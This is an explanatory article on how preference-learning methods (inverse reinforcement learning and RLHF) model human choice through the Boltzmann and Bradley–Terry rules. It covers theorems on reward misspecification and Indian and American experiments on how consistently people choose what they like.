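# Cultural variation in the implicit human models used by preference-learning systems

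## What preference-learning systems assume about people

A preference-learning system is an AI system that infers what people want from their behaviour, choices or ratings, and then acts on the result. Engineers build them because most goals are hard to write down. Nobody has a formula for a helpful answer or a considerate driving style, though people recognise both when they see them. So engineers collect data on human behaviour and fit a reward function to it, which is a rule that scores each outcome or answer by how much people want it.

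Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), the older method, infers a person's reward function from their actions, such as the routes a driver takes. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual way to turn a raw language model into an assistant. Hired annotators compare the model's answers to the same prompt. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their judgments, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

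Both methods need a human model, which is an assumption, stated or built in, about how a person with given wants behaves. The usual one comes from economics and mathematical psychology and has no term for culture. Researchers have largely not settled whether it describes people in general or only some populations. *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions* (Lindner and El-Assady, 2022) lists the influence of cultural differences as an open research question. A cultural skew could come from the assumed rule of choice, but also from the people who gave the feedback, the options they saw, or the language model that the reward model was built from.

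### Why behaviour alone does not reveal wants

A woman in a canteen takes tea and leaves the coffee. Two accounts fit what she did:

- She wants tea, and she picks what she wants most.
- She wants coffee, and she picks what she wants least.

The second account is absurd, but even a year of watching her would not rule it out, because both accounts predict tea every day.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that behaviour alone does not determine a person's reward function. They write π for the person's policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A planner p, which includes all the person's skills and biases, turns a reward function R into a policy. The pair (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour if p(R) = π. Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, since one can always posit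 a planner that ignores its input and outputs π. A more troubling construction is the planner −p, which does with any reward function what p does with its negative. Applying −p to −R gives exactly the same behaviour as applying p to R, so an observer cannot tell what a person wants from its opposite. The proof assumes that the observer already knows the policy perfectly, so more data on behaviour would not help.

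Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation does not rule out the reversed pair, which adds only a couple of minus signs and so is about as simple as the original. Some absurd accounts may even be simpler than the sensible one, such as a person who wants nothing and just happens to carry out π. A realistic account has to include a great deal about human error, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The claim that the realistic account is complex is weaker than the rest of the argument, because simplicity depends on the programming language used to measure it, and Armstrong and Mindermann offer the claim as a conjecture with supporting arguments.

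People infer each other's wants and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which wants are likely and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour, that did not come from observation alone. They add that these judgements vary between and within cultures. The way someone, including an engineer choosing a human model, divides another person's behaviour into wants and errors therefore partly reflects their own background.

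In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) describe a graduate student who starts a paper a month before the deadline, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. Most people would attribute this to the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long work takes. A system that assumes occasional random mistakes cannot distinguish this student from one who wanted to finish even later. A system that assumes strong impatience might infer that the student enjoys working long nights. Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data, using simulated agents with known biases. This sometimes worked better than relying on the wrong assumption, but the neural network that stood in for the planner was so inaccurate that its errors outweighed the benefit of learning. They also still had to assume either that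 the agent was close to optimal or that its rewards were known in some of the tasks.

### The Boltzmann rule and the Bradley–Terry formula

The assumption that most systems make is that people choose better options more often, in a particular mathematical form. Under Boltzmann-rational choice, the probability that a person picks option c is

P(c) = exp(β · r(c)) / Σ exp(β · r(c′))

where r(c) is the reward of c and the sum runs over every option c′ in the choice set, the options among which the person was choosing. The rationality parameter β says how closely choices follow reward. At β = 0 the person chooses at random, and as β grows the best option wins almost every time. Where an option has uncertain results, its expected reward takes the place of r(c).

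Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, showed that this rule covers many kinds of evidence, including demonstrations, comparisons, physical corrections of a robot and even switching a robot off. They also derived it as the description that assumes the least about someone who settles, on average, for a nearly best option. This is a reason to use the rule when little else is known about the person, but it is not evidence that people follow it.

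Now let the choice set hold only two answers, A and B. The rule becomes

P(A over B) = exp(β · r(A)) / [exp(β · r(A)) + exp(β · r(B))]

and dividing top and bottom by exp(β · r(A)) gives

P(A over B) = 1 / [1 + exp(−β · (r(A) − r(B)))].

With β set to 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model, which is used to train most reward models. If A and B have equal reward, people split evenly. If A's reward is higher by 1, 73% choose A, and if it is higher by 2, 88% do.

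The formula uses only the gap in reward between the two answers. Adding ten points to every answer's reward leaves the predicted choices unchanged, so comparisons can identify differences in reward but not its absolute level, as Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The formula also multiplies the gap by β, so a careful chooser with a mild preference (β = 2, gap 1) and a sloppier chooser with a strong one (β = 1, gap 2) both pick A 88% of the time. Fixing β at 1 hides this ambiguity because the fitted reward then includes the effect of β.

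In IRL the options are whole courses of action. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) gathered over 100,000 miles of GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. They assumed that the probability of a route was proportional to the exponential of its reward, which is the Boltzmann rule with β included in the reward. The reward was a weighted sum of road features such as speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn, and they chose the weights that made the observed routes most probable. The model's predicted routes matched about 79% of the distance of trips held back for testing, against 72% for a rule that always picked the fastest route. They call the result the drivers' "collective utility function", since it assigns the same wants to all 25.

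RLHF uses the Bradley–Terry formula to train the reward model. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed contractors pairs of video clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game. The contractors said which clip they preferred, and a network learned rewards that made those choices probable under the formula. OpenAI applied the method to general instructions with InstructGPT, which *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes. About 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and each ranking was split into pairs. For each pair, the training penalty was −log σ(r(winner) − r(loser)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). This is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability. (β has a different meaning in that paper's other formula, where it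 sets how strongly training holds the language model near its starting point.) Direct preference optimisation, a newer method, skips the separate reward model but uses the same formula in its training objective.

### What the formulas take for granted

Anyone who fits these formulas to real people and reads the result as "what people want" accepts the following.

1. Each choice follows the chooser's own reward. For InstructGPT, OpenAI asked its contractors to infer what the writer of the prompt intended, and gave them written guidance on truthfulness and harm. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* concedes that a contractor's guess could differ from what the user meant. The resulting scores mix the contractor's taste with a guess about a stranger and a company's instructions.

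2. β is the same for everyone. Suppose one group of annotators answers in a hurry or in a second language, and so makes more slips. Its choices sit nearer to 50–50, and a system with a fixed β takes the slips for indifference. Christiano and colleagues did allow for error, by assuming a 10% chance that the person answered at random, but they used that one figure for every contractor.

3. People weigh risk and delay in a standard way. Putting expected reward in the exponent leaves some room for caution, since a second thousand dollars can carry less reward than the first. It leaves none for misjudged probabilities, or for minding a loss more than an equal gain, both of which Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, count among the systematic ways in which people depart from the model. As for delay, Christiano and colleagues simply add up the reward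 over a clip, and note that one could read this as treating the person as indifferent to when things happen. Other systems discount the future at a constant rate. But people who prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 sometimes take the $100 once the thirtieth day arrives, and no constant rate produces that reversal.

4. The system knows the choice set. This is safe enough when two answers sit side by side on a screen. With demonstrations the engineers have to guess what else the person could have done, and Jeon and colleagues warn that a wrong guess can spoil the inference. Ziebart and colleagues, for example, compared each taxi route with a fixed class of reasonably good routes. A driver who had never heard of one of those roads would still count as having rejected it.

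5. Behaviour reflects stable wants more than circumstance. A family that buys the cheapest rice every week may dislike it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that matching a system to a person's reward function treats preferences as static, complete, acontextual and asocial. "Complete" means that the person can rank any two options. Christiano and colleagues let contractors declare two clips impossible to compare, and then left those verdicts out of the data. Lindner and El-Assady argue instead for human models that vary with the person and the setting and change over time.

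6. All annotators share one reward function. Imagine that 60% of annotators always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. The Bradley–Terry model fits a gap of about 0.4 in A's favour, exactly as it would for a single population in which everyone leaned slightly towards A. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, report a proof that pairwise comparisons cannot reveal the hidden types of annotator in such a mixture, and that identifying them takes rankings of three or more answers. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Some of the remaining disagreement must be carelessness and some may be a real difference in wants, but the standard formula treats all of it as noise around a common reward. Some newer methods drop this assumption.

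Several critics go further and reject preferences as the thing to learn from. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces RLHF to revealed preference theory, the economic theory that choices reveal what people prefer, and argues that developers have used preferences in place of values. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that people construct their preferences from reasons and values, some of which they may refuse to trade off against each other. If this is right, it applies to people in every culture, so it does not by itself show that the human model is Western.

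These assumptions have survived because they make learning tractable and the products work. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to those of GPT-3, the model it was fine-tuned from, 85% of the time. But the same vendors supplied both these contractors and the separate group whose judgments trained the reward model, so the result is weak evidence of what anyone else would prefer.

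### Populations, countries and cultures

Psychology has the same problem with its own samples. Most participants in its studies come from societies that have been called WEIRD since 2010, short for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. Over 90% live in the United States, Canada or a few western European countries, while between 5% and 8% come from the rest of the world, which has about 87% of the world's population. This matters because representative surveys of about 80,000 people found substantial differences between countries in patience and willingness to take risks, which are among the traits that the formulas treat as standard.

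The psychologists who coined the term WEIRD warned against dividing the world into WEIRD and non-WEIRD societies. Two societies that fall outside the label may have nothing else in common.

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel give a finer description, using two axes drawn from the World Values Survey, a series of national opinion surveys begun in 1981. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion, deference to authority and national pride, to secular-rational ones. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which emphasise tolerance, trust and a say in public life. Sweden scores high on both. China is fairly secular-rational but closer to the survival end, and the United States is more traditional than most countries of similar wealth. Researchers often use the Inglehart–Welzel dimensions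 to study whose values an AI system reflects. The dimensions summarise what people tell interviewers they value, so they are relevant to the content of a reward function but hardly to β, the choice set or the treatment of risk.

Each point on that map is a country's average, and people within a country differ a great deal. Suppose two countries' averages on some value differ by half a standard deviation, which many psychologists would call a medium-sized gap. A randomly chosen person from the lower-scoring country will still score higher than a randomly chosen person from the other about 36% of the time. If the countries have equal populations and equal spread, the difference between them accounts for roughly 6% of the total variation among their people. A gap of that size can matter to a system that serves millions, but it helps very little in predicting any one user's values.

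Country is also a poor proxy for culture, which here means the values, norms and habits that people learn from those around them. A country may contain several cultures, some of which extend into other countries. Comparing countries also means comparing incomes, prices, schools, courts and the languages in which participants read the questions, and any of these can change a person's choices without changing their values. Researchers record country because it is easy to record, but a difference between two national samples is not enough to make culture the likely explanation. That takes further evidence, such as a comparison of people with similar incomes or of regions within one country.

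### Different wants, or different ways of choosing

Two populations may differ in what they want (R in Armstrong and Mindermann's notation) or in how they turn wants into choices (p). People often conflate these differences, and choice data alone are not enough to tell them apart.

In a Bradley–Terry model, choice rates alone don't show whether a population has stronger preferences or chooses more consistently. Suppose 73% of people in one population choose A over B, and 88% in another. If β, which measures consistency, is 1 in both, the second population wants A over B twice as strongly. If instead the reward gap is 1 in both, the second population has a β of 2 and merely chooses more consistently. Both interpretations fit the data perfectly. A system that must later trade A against a third good should give up more to provide A to the second population if its preference is stronger, but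 should treat both populations alike if they differ only in consistency.

One way to separate how people choose from what they value is to study tasks where the experimenter sets the reward. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022), which proposes a rival human model, argues that if the Boltzmann rule cannot explain behaviour when the reward is known, it cannot be used to recover the correct reward from behaviour alone. An experimenter can therefore pay people in several countries for each choice and estimate β, or their treatment of risk, without having to infer what they value in the rest of their lives. However, the experimenter may still not know how much the payment is worth to each participant. Five dollars buys more in Delhi than in Boston, and a participant who finds the sum trivial may choose carelessly for that reason alone.

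## How a wrong human model changes the inferred reward

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves that a slight error in the human model can make the inferred reward either slightly or wildly wrong, under different conditions. This matters because no human model will ever match people exactly. If the reward were only slightly wrong, engineers could keep improving their models, and a population that behaved a little differently from the model would be misread only a little. A better model would be no protection if slight errors could still make the reward wildly wrong.

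### Two theorems about small errors

Hong and colleagues represent a reward function as a list of numbers θ, which might include the value of reaching a goal. A person whose true numbers are θ* follows a policy π*, which gives the probability of each action in each state, or situation. The system has no access to π*, so it assumes a policy π̃, usually the Boltzmann policy, and picks the numbers θ̃ that make the recorded actions most probable under π̃. They measure the error in the inferred reward as the squared distance ‖θ̃ − θ*‖².

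The error in the human model is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. In a single state it is

D_KL(π* ‖ π̃) = Σ π*(a) · log[π*(a) / π̃(a)]

with the sum running over every action a. It is zero when the model is exactly right. If a person picks A 88% of the time and the model predicts 73%, it is about 0.07.

The instability theorem applies to any task with continuous actions, such as steering. For any assumed model, any recorded data and any positive number ε, however small, there is a possible person whose behaviour stays within a KL divergence of ε from the model in every state and for every reward, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidate rewards. Unlucky data cannot explain the error, because every recorded action is the one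 this person was most likely to take.

In their proof, Hong and colleagues construct a hypothetical person to fit the recorded data. They start from the assumed model and choose a reward θ* far from θ̃, the reward the system will infer. They then draw a tiny interval around each recorded action and raise the probability inside those intervals, but only for a person whose reward is θ*. If the intervals are narrow enough, this hardly changes the person's overall behaviour, so the KL divergence between the assumed model and the true policy is as small as one likes. Because all the data lie inside the intervals, someone who knew the true policy would take the data as strong evidence for θ*, while the system still infers θ̃.

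The construction is adversarial because the person's quirk must match the recorded actions exactly, so different data would require a different hypothetical person. For example, a driver recorded steering at 10 degrees must have a strange attraction to 10 degrees and almost none to 10.1.

**The stability theorem.** If both policies are strongly log-concave, then

E[‖θ̃ − θ*‖²] ≤ (2/c) · E[D_KL(π* ‖ π̃)].

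The left side is the squared error in the inferred reward, averaged over the datasets the person might produce. On the right, the KL divergence is evaluated only at the true reward and averaged over the states the person actually visits. The constant c comes from the log-concavity condition and must be positive.

The condition requires that, for any action in any state, the logarithm of the action's probability, plotted against θ, bends downwards everywhere at least as sharply as a parabola with curvature c. As θ rises, an action may become more likely and then less likely, but it can't become more likely again. Hong and colleagues give the example of someone who prefers chocolate to vanilla and won't switch to vanilla when the chocolate improves. They also show that the condition can fail in a very simple task, a three-by-three grid in which going up is best when θ is low or high but not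 in between.

With plenty of data, the bound follows in three steps:

1. At the true reward, the assumed model explains the person's actions less well than the person's own policy does. The average shortfall in log-probability is exactly the KL divergence.
2. The inferred θ̃ is the model's best fit, so it explains the actions at least as well as θ* does. It still can't beat the person's own policy, so moving from θ* to θ̃ gains at most the KL divergence.
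3. Under strong log-concavity, being a distance d from the best fit costs at least (c/2) · d². So (c/2) · d² is at most the KL divergence, and d² is at most 2/c times it.

Suppose people with a β of 2 prefer A to B by a reward gap of 1, and the system assumes a β of 1. They pick A 88% of the time, so the system infers a gap of 2, and the squared error is 1. If the gap is known to lie between −2 and 2, c is about 0.07 and the theorem's upper bound on the squared error is 1.9. If the gap could be any size, c would be zero and the theorem would give no bound, because once a choice is almost certain, a larger gap barely changes its probability.

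A bound that is linear can also be very steep. Hong and colleagues work out what it implies for impatience, using the discount factor γ, the weight that a person gives to a reward one step later. The KL divergence is at most

2 · |A| · R_max · |γ̃ − γ*| / [(1 − γ̃)(1 − γ*)]

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max the largest reward, γ* the person's discount factor and γ̃ the assumed one. With five actions, a largest reward of 4, and factors of 0.98 assumed and 0.9 actual, this comes to 1,600, which is too high to rule anything out.

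### Tests on grids and a lunar lander

Experimental results were more encouraging than those upper bounds. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could head past lava for a distant goal or stop at a nearer waypoint worth less. Each move had a 30% chance of going astray. Some simulated people underestimated that chance and headed for the goal, while others were short-sighted and favoured the waypoint. Hong and colleagues gradually strengthened each bias while the system kept assuming noisy but unbiased choice. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew with the KL divergence, but less than proportionally, and small divergences produced small errors.

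They found the same in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a pad. The system had to infer where the pad was from how the craft flew. Some simulated pilots misjudged how strongly the engines pushed sideways, and others were still learning to fly.

Ten people also played a version with simpler controls. They tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. Hong and colleagues trained a network to imitate the ten and treated it as the true human policy. As they gradually moved the assumed model towards it, the inferred reward steadily improved. The paper thanks members of two groups at the University of California, Berkeley, for providing demonstrations, but doesn't give the players' nationalities or ages. Because the network pooled data from all ten players, the test could not show whether one model suited some of them better than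 others. The test also involved only one unknown number, the position of the pad.

### An objection from the discount factor

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, object to Hong and colleagues' use of squared distance to measure error, because it can be tiny between opposite rewards. If an outcome is worth 0.01 to a person and the system infers −0.01, the numbers are close but the system will avoid what the person wants. Skalse and Abate instead measure how differently two reward functions rank the available policies. They prove that, if the form of the reward function is unrestricted, any error in the assumed discount factor or the assumed effects of actions, however small, can leave the inferred reward nearly unrelated to the true one.

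Some rewards have no effect on behaviour, so they cannot be inferred from it. Suppose a person receives a bonus for entering a room and a penalty for leaving it, set so that the two cancel once the person discounts the later penalty. However large the pair is, it doesn't affect any decision. But the two cancel at only one discount factor. A system that assumes a factor of 0.95 may infer a reward that includes an enormous bonus and penalty of this kind, because they cancel at that factor. If the person's factor is 0.94, they no longer cancel, and the difference can outweigh everything else in the reward.

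This is a worst case, and Skalse and Abate suggest that restricting the candidate rewards might avoid it. They also report that a wrong β does no harm by their measure, provided the system knows the person's full policy. The error scales the whole reward function up or down without changing how it ranks policies.

### A short-sighted person misread

In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied the effects of ordinary biases by simulating people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism and an illusion of control. They produced these by altering the standard planning formula, in which the value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows.

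In one example, a person on an icy grid can walk to a reward at the bottom or another at the top. Say the top reward is worth 4 and the bottom one is worth 1. The person plans at most four steps ahead, and the top reward is further away than that, so they don't consider it and walk to the bottom one.

A system that assumes Boltzmann choice also assumes that the person compared both rewards. If β is 10 and we ignore distance and slipping, it predicts that someone with these preferences will choose the top reward about e³⁰ (ten trillion) times as often as the bottom one. A single trip to the bottom therefore leads the system to almost rule out the person's true preferences. It concludes that the bottom reward is worth nearly as much as the top one, or more, and a robot acting on that conclusion would fetch the wrong thing even when both were within easy reach.

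Chan and colleagues compared the harm from a person's bias with the harm from using the wrong model of that person. They scored the system by the probability it ended up giving to the true reward. When the system knew the person's irrationality, its score varied somewhat from one kind of irrationality to another. The harm from assuming Boltzmann choice instead "greatly outweighs" this variation. In some cases the system would have done better to ignore the behaviour and keep its initial beliefs.

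A bias could even help a system infer the reward, provided the system modelled it correctly. In a simulated merging task, a far-sighted driver merged in much the same way however much they cared about speed, so the system learned almost nothing from the merge. A short-sighted driver who cared a lot about speed tried to overtake by leaving the road, and the system learned about half of what there was to learn. A system that knew the kind of bias but not its strength usually did better than one that assumed Boltzmann choice. If that carries over to real people, a system could allow for impatience without first measuring it precisely in every country.

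Chan and colleagues used no human participants. They point out that experimenters can't assign someone a bias and have no independent record of a real person's reward to check the inferred reward against.

### Why it is worse to overestimate β

Skalse and Abate's reassurance about β depends on knowing everything the person would do. In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2023) show that β matters a great deal when only a handful of choices are known. In their simulations, overestimating how consistent people were led to much worse decisions, while underestimating it did little harm.

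When someone picks an option worth 1 less than the best one available, the Boltzmann rule gives that choice a probability of at most e^(−β) under the person's true reward. With an assumed β of 1, that limit is 37%, and the system can treat the choice as a mistake. With an assumed β of 5, it is 0.7%, and the system will favor almost any reward function that makes the mistake look deliberate. Too low a β mostly makes the system less certain about the reward. If the person never errs, the true reward still fits the data as well as any other, whatever the assumed β. Ghosal and colleagues therefore advise underestimating β rather than overestimating it.

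A group may choose less consistently than the people whose choices engineers used to set β, a possibility that researchers have tested in India and the United States. The system would then infer preferences from more of that group's slips, with high confidence.

Ghosal and colleagues also fitted β to each simulated person, using tasks in which the experimenter had set the reward. This helped with short-sighted simulated people but not with optimistic ones, whose behaviour no value of β described well. Seven people aged 21 to 58 then took part in a user study on a grid with slippery controls. Fitting β improved what the system learned from their demonstrations but made little difference to what it learned from their comparisons, nearly all of which were correct. Ghosal and colleagues do not say what country the seven lived in or how they recruited them. Including the ten people in Hong and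 colleagues' study, the two studies had 17 participants, too few to compare populations even if their backgrounds were known.

Even with a fitted β, the Boltzmann model makes an odd assumption about people. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that a perfect Boltzmann chooser would have to know the exact value of every option before making random errors among them. Researchers have begun to relax the model, and *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) proposes letting β vary from response to response.

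### Learning the bias from data

If no fixed rule fits, a system might learn how people plan. Shah and colleagues tried this with 12 kinds of simulated person in random grids, and measured how much of the available reward a system earned by acting on what it had inferred. On average, a system that assumed perfect choice earned 67%, and one that assumed Boltzmann choice earned 80%. A neural network that learned to plan from 7,000 examples with known rewards earned 90%. But when the simulated person really was optimal, the network earned 87%, while an exact planner earned 98%.

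They also tried learning the planner and the rewards together, with no known rewards. This worked only if the network began by imitating an optimal agent. Without that step, the system earned between −4% and 3% of the available reward. Armstrong and Mindermann's proof gives reason to expect this failure.

*Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to infer reward directly from behaviour, without a planner. The network scored close to the maximum on Shah and colleagues' benchmark. The method needs examples of behaviour with known rewards, and its guarantee holds only if the people it later serves behave like the people in those examples. Training it in one country and using it in another could break that condition without any visible sign.

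Other researchers keep an explicit model of the mind and estimate its settings from behaviour, an approach known as inverse planning. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) model drivers who can't attend to everything on the road. They suggest that someone who has driven for years in North Dakota learns to look out for ice, while a driver from southern California may overlook it. Both want to arrive safely, but a system that assumes full attention might infer that the Californian doesn't mind ice, or even likes it.

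Banerjee and colleagues tested standard IRL on a simulated driver of this second kind. They gave the system the true penalties for hitting cones and parked cars, and let it add a reward for driving on ice and adjust β, the discount factor and a rate of random errors. It still could not reproduce the driving. The imitation was more erratic and sometimes missed its destination. It also mostly crossed one of two ice patches, while the original driver had crossed both about equally often.

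Banerjee and colleagues' method recovered the attention habits of 1,000 simulated drivers on a grid, though it did less well for parked cars than for ice and cones. It also worked for 215 simulated drivers in scenes from real traffic, with about 12 minutes of driving from each. *More Than Irrational* (2025) describes a method that estimated a simulated person's memory limit from fewer than 100 observed steps. Neither method was tested on human behaviour, and Banerjee and colleagues assumed that the reward was already known. A system facing an unfamiliar population would have to estimate biases and wants together, which remains the harder problem.

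### Which theorem fits a cultural difference?

The instability theorem is poor support for the claim that small cultural differences could ruin reward learning. It depends on a person whose unusual choices happen to be the ones recorded, and no culture produces people like that. A cultural difference in how people choose would be systematic. People who are less patient than the model assumes are less patient on most days and in most tasks, whether or not anyone is recording.

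The stability theorem fits better, but more data will not shrink its bound, because a systematic difference does not average out. The KL divergence also depends on whose behaviour it is computed from, so a single human model has a different bound for each population. A model could be nearly right for researchers in Berkeley and badly wrong elsewhere, and testing it in Berkeley would not reveal the problem.

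The bound also requires log-concavity. When someone compares two answers, the Bradley–Terry formula meets this condition as long as the gaps in reward stay within limits, and discounting doesn't affect the choice. But the parameters of a real reward model are the weights of a large neural network, and there is little reason to expect log-concavity in those. Hong and colleagues warn that anyone who relies on the bound where the condition fails could get a catastrophically wrong reward without knowing it.

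Skalse and Abate's result is probably more relevant to IRL, where people plan over many steps. Patience varies between countries, and their worst case needs only an ordinary person whose discount factor differs slightly from the one the system assumes. The reward function inferred in that case is strange, and engineers can exclude many such functions by allowing only a few sensible features, as Ziebart and colleagues did with speed, lanes and turns. The engineers then have to know what matters to drivers in each place, since a system can't infer a preference for something its features leave out.

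## Do choices reveal preferences equally in India and the United States?

Choices alone do not distinguish how strongly people like things from how consistently they choose what they like, but psychologists can separate the two by asking people how much they like each item before they choose. Savani, Markus and Conner (2008), in *Let Your Preference Be Your Guide?*, did this with college students in Mumbai and northern California. Across six studies, the Indian students had preferences as definite as the Americans' but chose their favourites less often.

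### Rating, choosing and keeping a pen

Most of the goods were everyday items such as chairs, cups, umbrellas and watches. Students saw them on a screen, one at a time, and rated how much they liked each from 1 to 4. When choosing, they saw four items of the same kind together, such as four cotton shirts. Savani and colleagues matched the four for price, quality and availability so that little besides liking would influence the choice.

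| Measure (Indian and American participants) | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Time to rate an item (90 and 88) | 1.75 s | 1.65 s |
| Gave an item the same rating twice (90 and 88) | 60% | 63% |
| Time to choose one of four items (90 and 86) | 4.25 s | 3.79 s |
| Chose the top-rated item on screen (30 and 30) | 63% | 73% |
| Chose the top-rated pen to keep (60 and 49) | 62% | 84% |
| Liked a pen less if the experimenter took away their own choice (97 and 68) | No | Yes |
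| Liked a pen less if the experimenter picked it (47 and 59) | No | Yes |

The evidence from response times is weak. Indian students were about 6% slower than American students at rating and 12% slower at choosing, and only the difference in choosing times was statistically significant. Savani and colleagues take this as a sign that Indian students consider more than what they like when they choose, but the paper reports no test of whether the two delays differ. As a check, 59 more students in Mumbai looked at sets of four shoes. Those choosing a pair for themselves took 3.8 seconds, and those looking for the one pair without laces took 2.7. This shows that the students could respond quickly to four pictures, but not that Indians find choosing harder than Americans do, since no Americans took the test.

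The pen experiment is better evidence because the students kept what they chose. They rated five black gel pens on six questions about qualities such as the look, the ink and how the pen wrote, and then chose one. About 41 of the 49 Americans took the pen they had rated highest, compared with 37 of the 60 Indians. With samples this small, the true gap could plausibly be from 6 to 38 percentage points.

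In the last two studies some students ended up with a pen that someone else had picked. In one, the experimenter let them choose a pen and then took it back, with the excuse that it was the last of its kind. In the other, the experimenter simply handed one over and said "I choose this pen for you." Americans rated these pens clearly lower than other Americans rated the pens they had chosen themselves, although the two groups mostly received the same models. The Indian students' ratings hardly moved. (A clerical error gave the two countries different rating scales in the study with the excuse, but the other study used one scale and came out the same way.)

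So for the Americans, a pen's value depended partly on how they got it. A reward function that scores only the outcome, such as owning pen B, omits this. A shopping assistant built on such a function could buy American users exactly what they would have bought themselves and still leave them less pleased.

### Disjoint and conjoint agency

Savani and colleagues explain the difference with two models of agency, or shared ideas about how a good person acts. Under the disjoint model, which they consider widespread in middle-class North America, a good action follows from one's own preferences and goals and is independent of other people. Under the conjoint model, which they expected to find in India, a good action responds to other people's expectations and to one's role, and it may require holding back one's own preferences. They treat these models as ideas that people absorb from institutions,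 products and daily routines and help to maintain, rather than as personality types.

Savani and colleagues quote the psychologist Joan Miller, who describes conjoint agency as "freely acting to meet the perceived requirements of duty". It is easy to mistake for weakness or indecision. In earlier research, Miller and a colleague asked people whether they had as much responsibility to help someone they disliked as someone they liked. Americans felt more responsible for the people they liked, while Indians felt obliged either way.

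The Boltzmann rule looks a lot like the disjoint model with random errors added, at least when engineers take the reward to be what the person likes. But the mathematics also allows the reward to include duty or a parent's expected reaction.

### What the pen figures imply for β

Suppose each student likes one pen more than the rest by a gap g, and likes the other four equally. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability of taking the favourite is

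P = exp(βg) / [exp(βg) + 4]

which rearranges to

βg = ln[4P / (1 − P)].

For the Americans, P is 0.84 and βg is about 3.04. For the Indian students, P is 0.62 and βg is about 1.88. If both groups like their favourite pen equally strongly, the Indian β is about 62% of the American one.

A system that applied the American β to the Indian students' choices would infer a liking gap only 62% as large as the real one. It would underestimate how much they care which pen they get, and might swap their favourite for a small saving elsewhere. In the simulations described earlier, assuming too high a β was also more damaging than assuming too low a β.

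The 62% is a rough estimate. A follow-up group of 102 Indian students chose their favourite pen 67% of the time, which raises the figure to 69%. The on-screen choices, which had three rival items instead of four, give 78%. But the Indian students' pen ratings were more spread out than the Americans'. If both groups used the scale in the same way, the Indian liking gap may have been larger, which would make the true ratio of the βs even lower.

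A different problem arises when both groups' choices go into one reward model. Suppose half the annotators prefer answer A by a reward gap of 1 and have a β of 3.04, while the other half prefer B by the same gap and have a β of 1.88. The more consistent group picks A about 95% of the time and the less consistent group about 13%, so A wins 54% of comparisons. The Bradley–Terry model turns this into a reward gap of about 0.175 in A's favour.

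The two groups are the same size and care equally, so the fair result is a tie. But a system that produces the higher-scoring answer will always favor the more consistent group's answer. The other group would have to supply about 55% of the comparisons for a tie. This bias is small, and any real difference in majority opinion could outweigh it. Models with a separate β for each annotator could remove the bias, provided that a low β reflects noise.

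### Noise, other people's expectations, or restraint

Noise might affect either the ratings or the choices. The Indian students' answers to the six questions agreed with each other as well as the Americans' did, which suggests that they did not rate the pens carelessly. Savani and colleagues also considered politeness, since a student might think it greedy to take the most expensive pen for ten minutes' work. They asked the follow-up group to guess the prices. How much these students liked a pen predicted whether they took it, but their guess at its price did not.

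These checks address careless ratings and one kind of manners, but careless choosing is harder to rule out. The timed choices among four items provide some evidence against it. Both groups' choices were far from random, and the Indian students agreed with one another more than the Americans did, whereas pure carelessness would have spread their choices more evenly. This is only a hint, because more varied tastes among the Americans would produce the same pattern. The Indian students may have shared some standard other than liking. Savani and colleagues mention unpublished work in which the perceived practicality of an item predicted Indian choices better than American ones.

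If a model's error comes from leaving out other people's expectations, lowering β is the wrong way to correct it. Suppose a student likes a red shirt more than a blue one by 2, but the family prefers the blue and their wish counts for 1.5. The net gap is 0.5, so with a β of 1 the student picks red 62% of the time. A system that models only the student's own liking can match this rate by setting β to about 0.25. It will then predict erratic choices everywhere, even though the same student picks the favourite 88% of the time when the family has no opinion.

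Savani and colleagues tried hard to catch this effect and failed. They ran five experiments that made the situation more or less social for Indian students:

- circling either "I" or "we" in a story beforehand
- describing their own preferences or their friends'
- choosing alone or with a friend monitoring their answers
- choosing a pen alone or in a pair with a friend
- choosing a pen for themselves in private, or for a friend who was watching

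The link between ratings and choices did not change detectably in any of them. They conclude that the missing social setting probably did not cause the gap between the countries.

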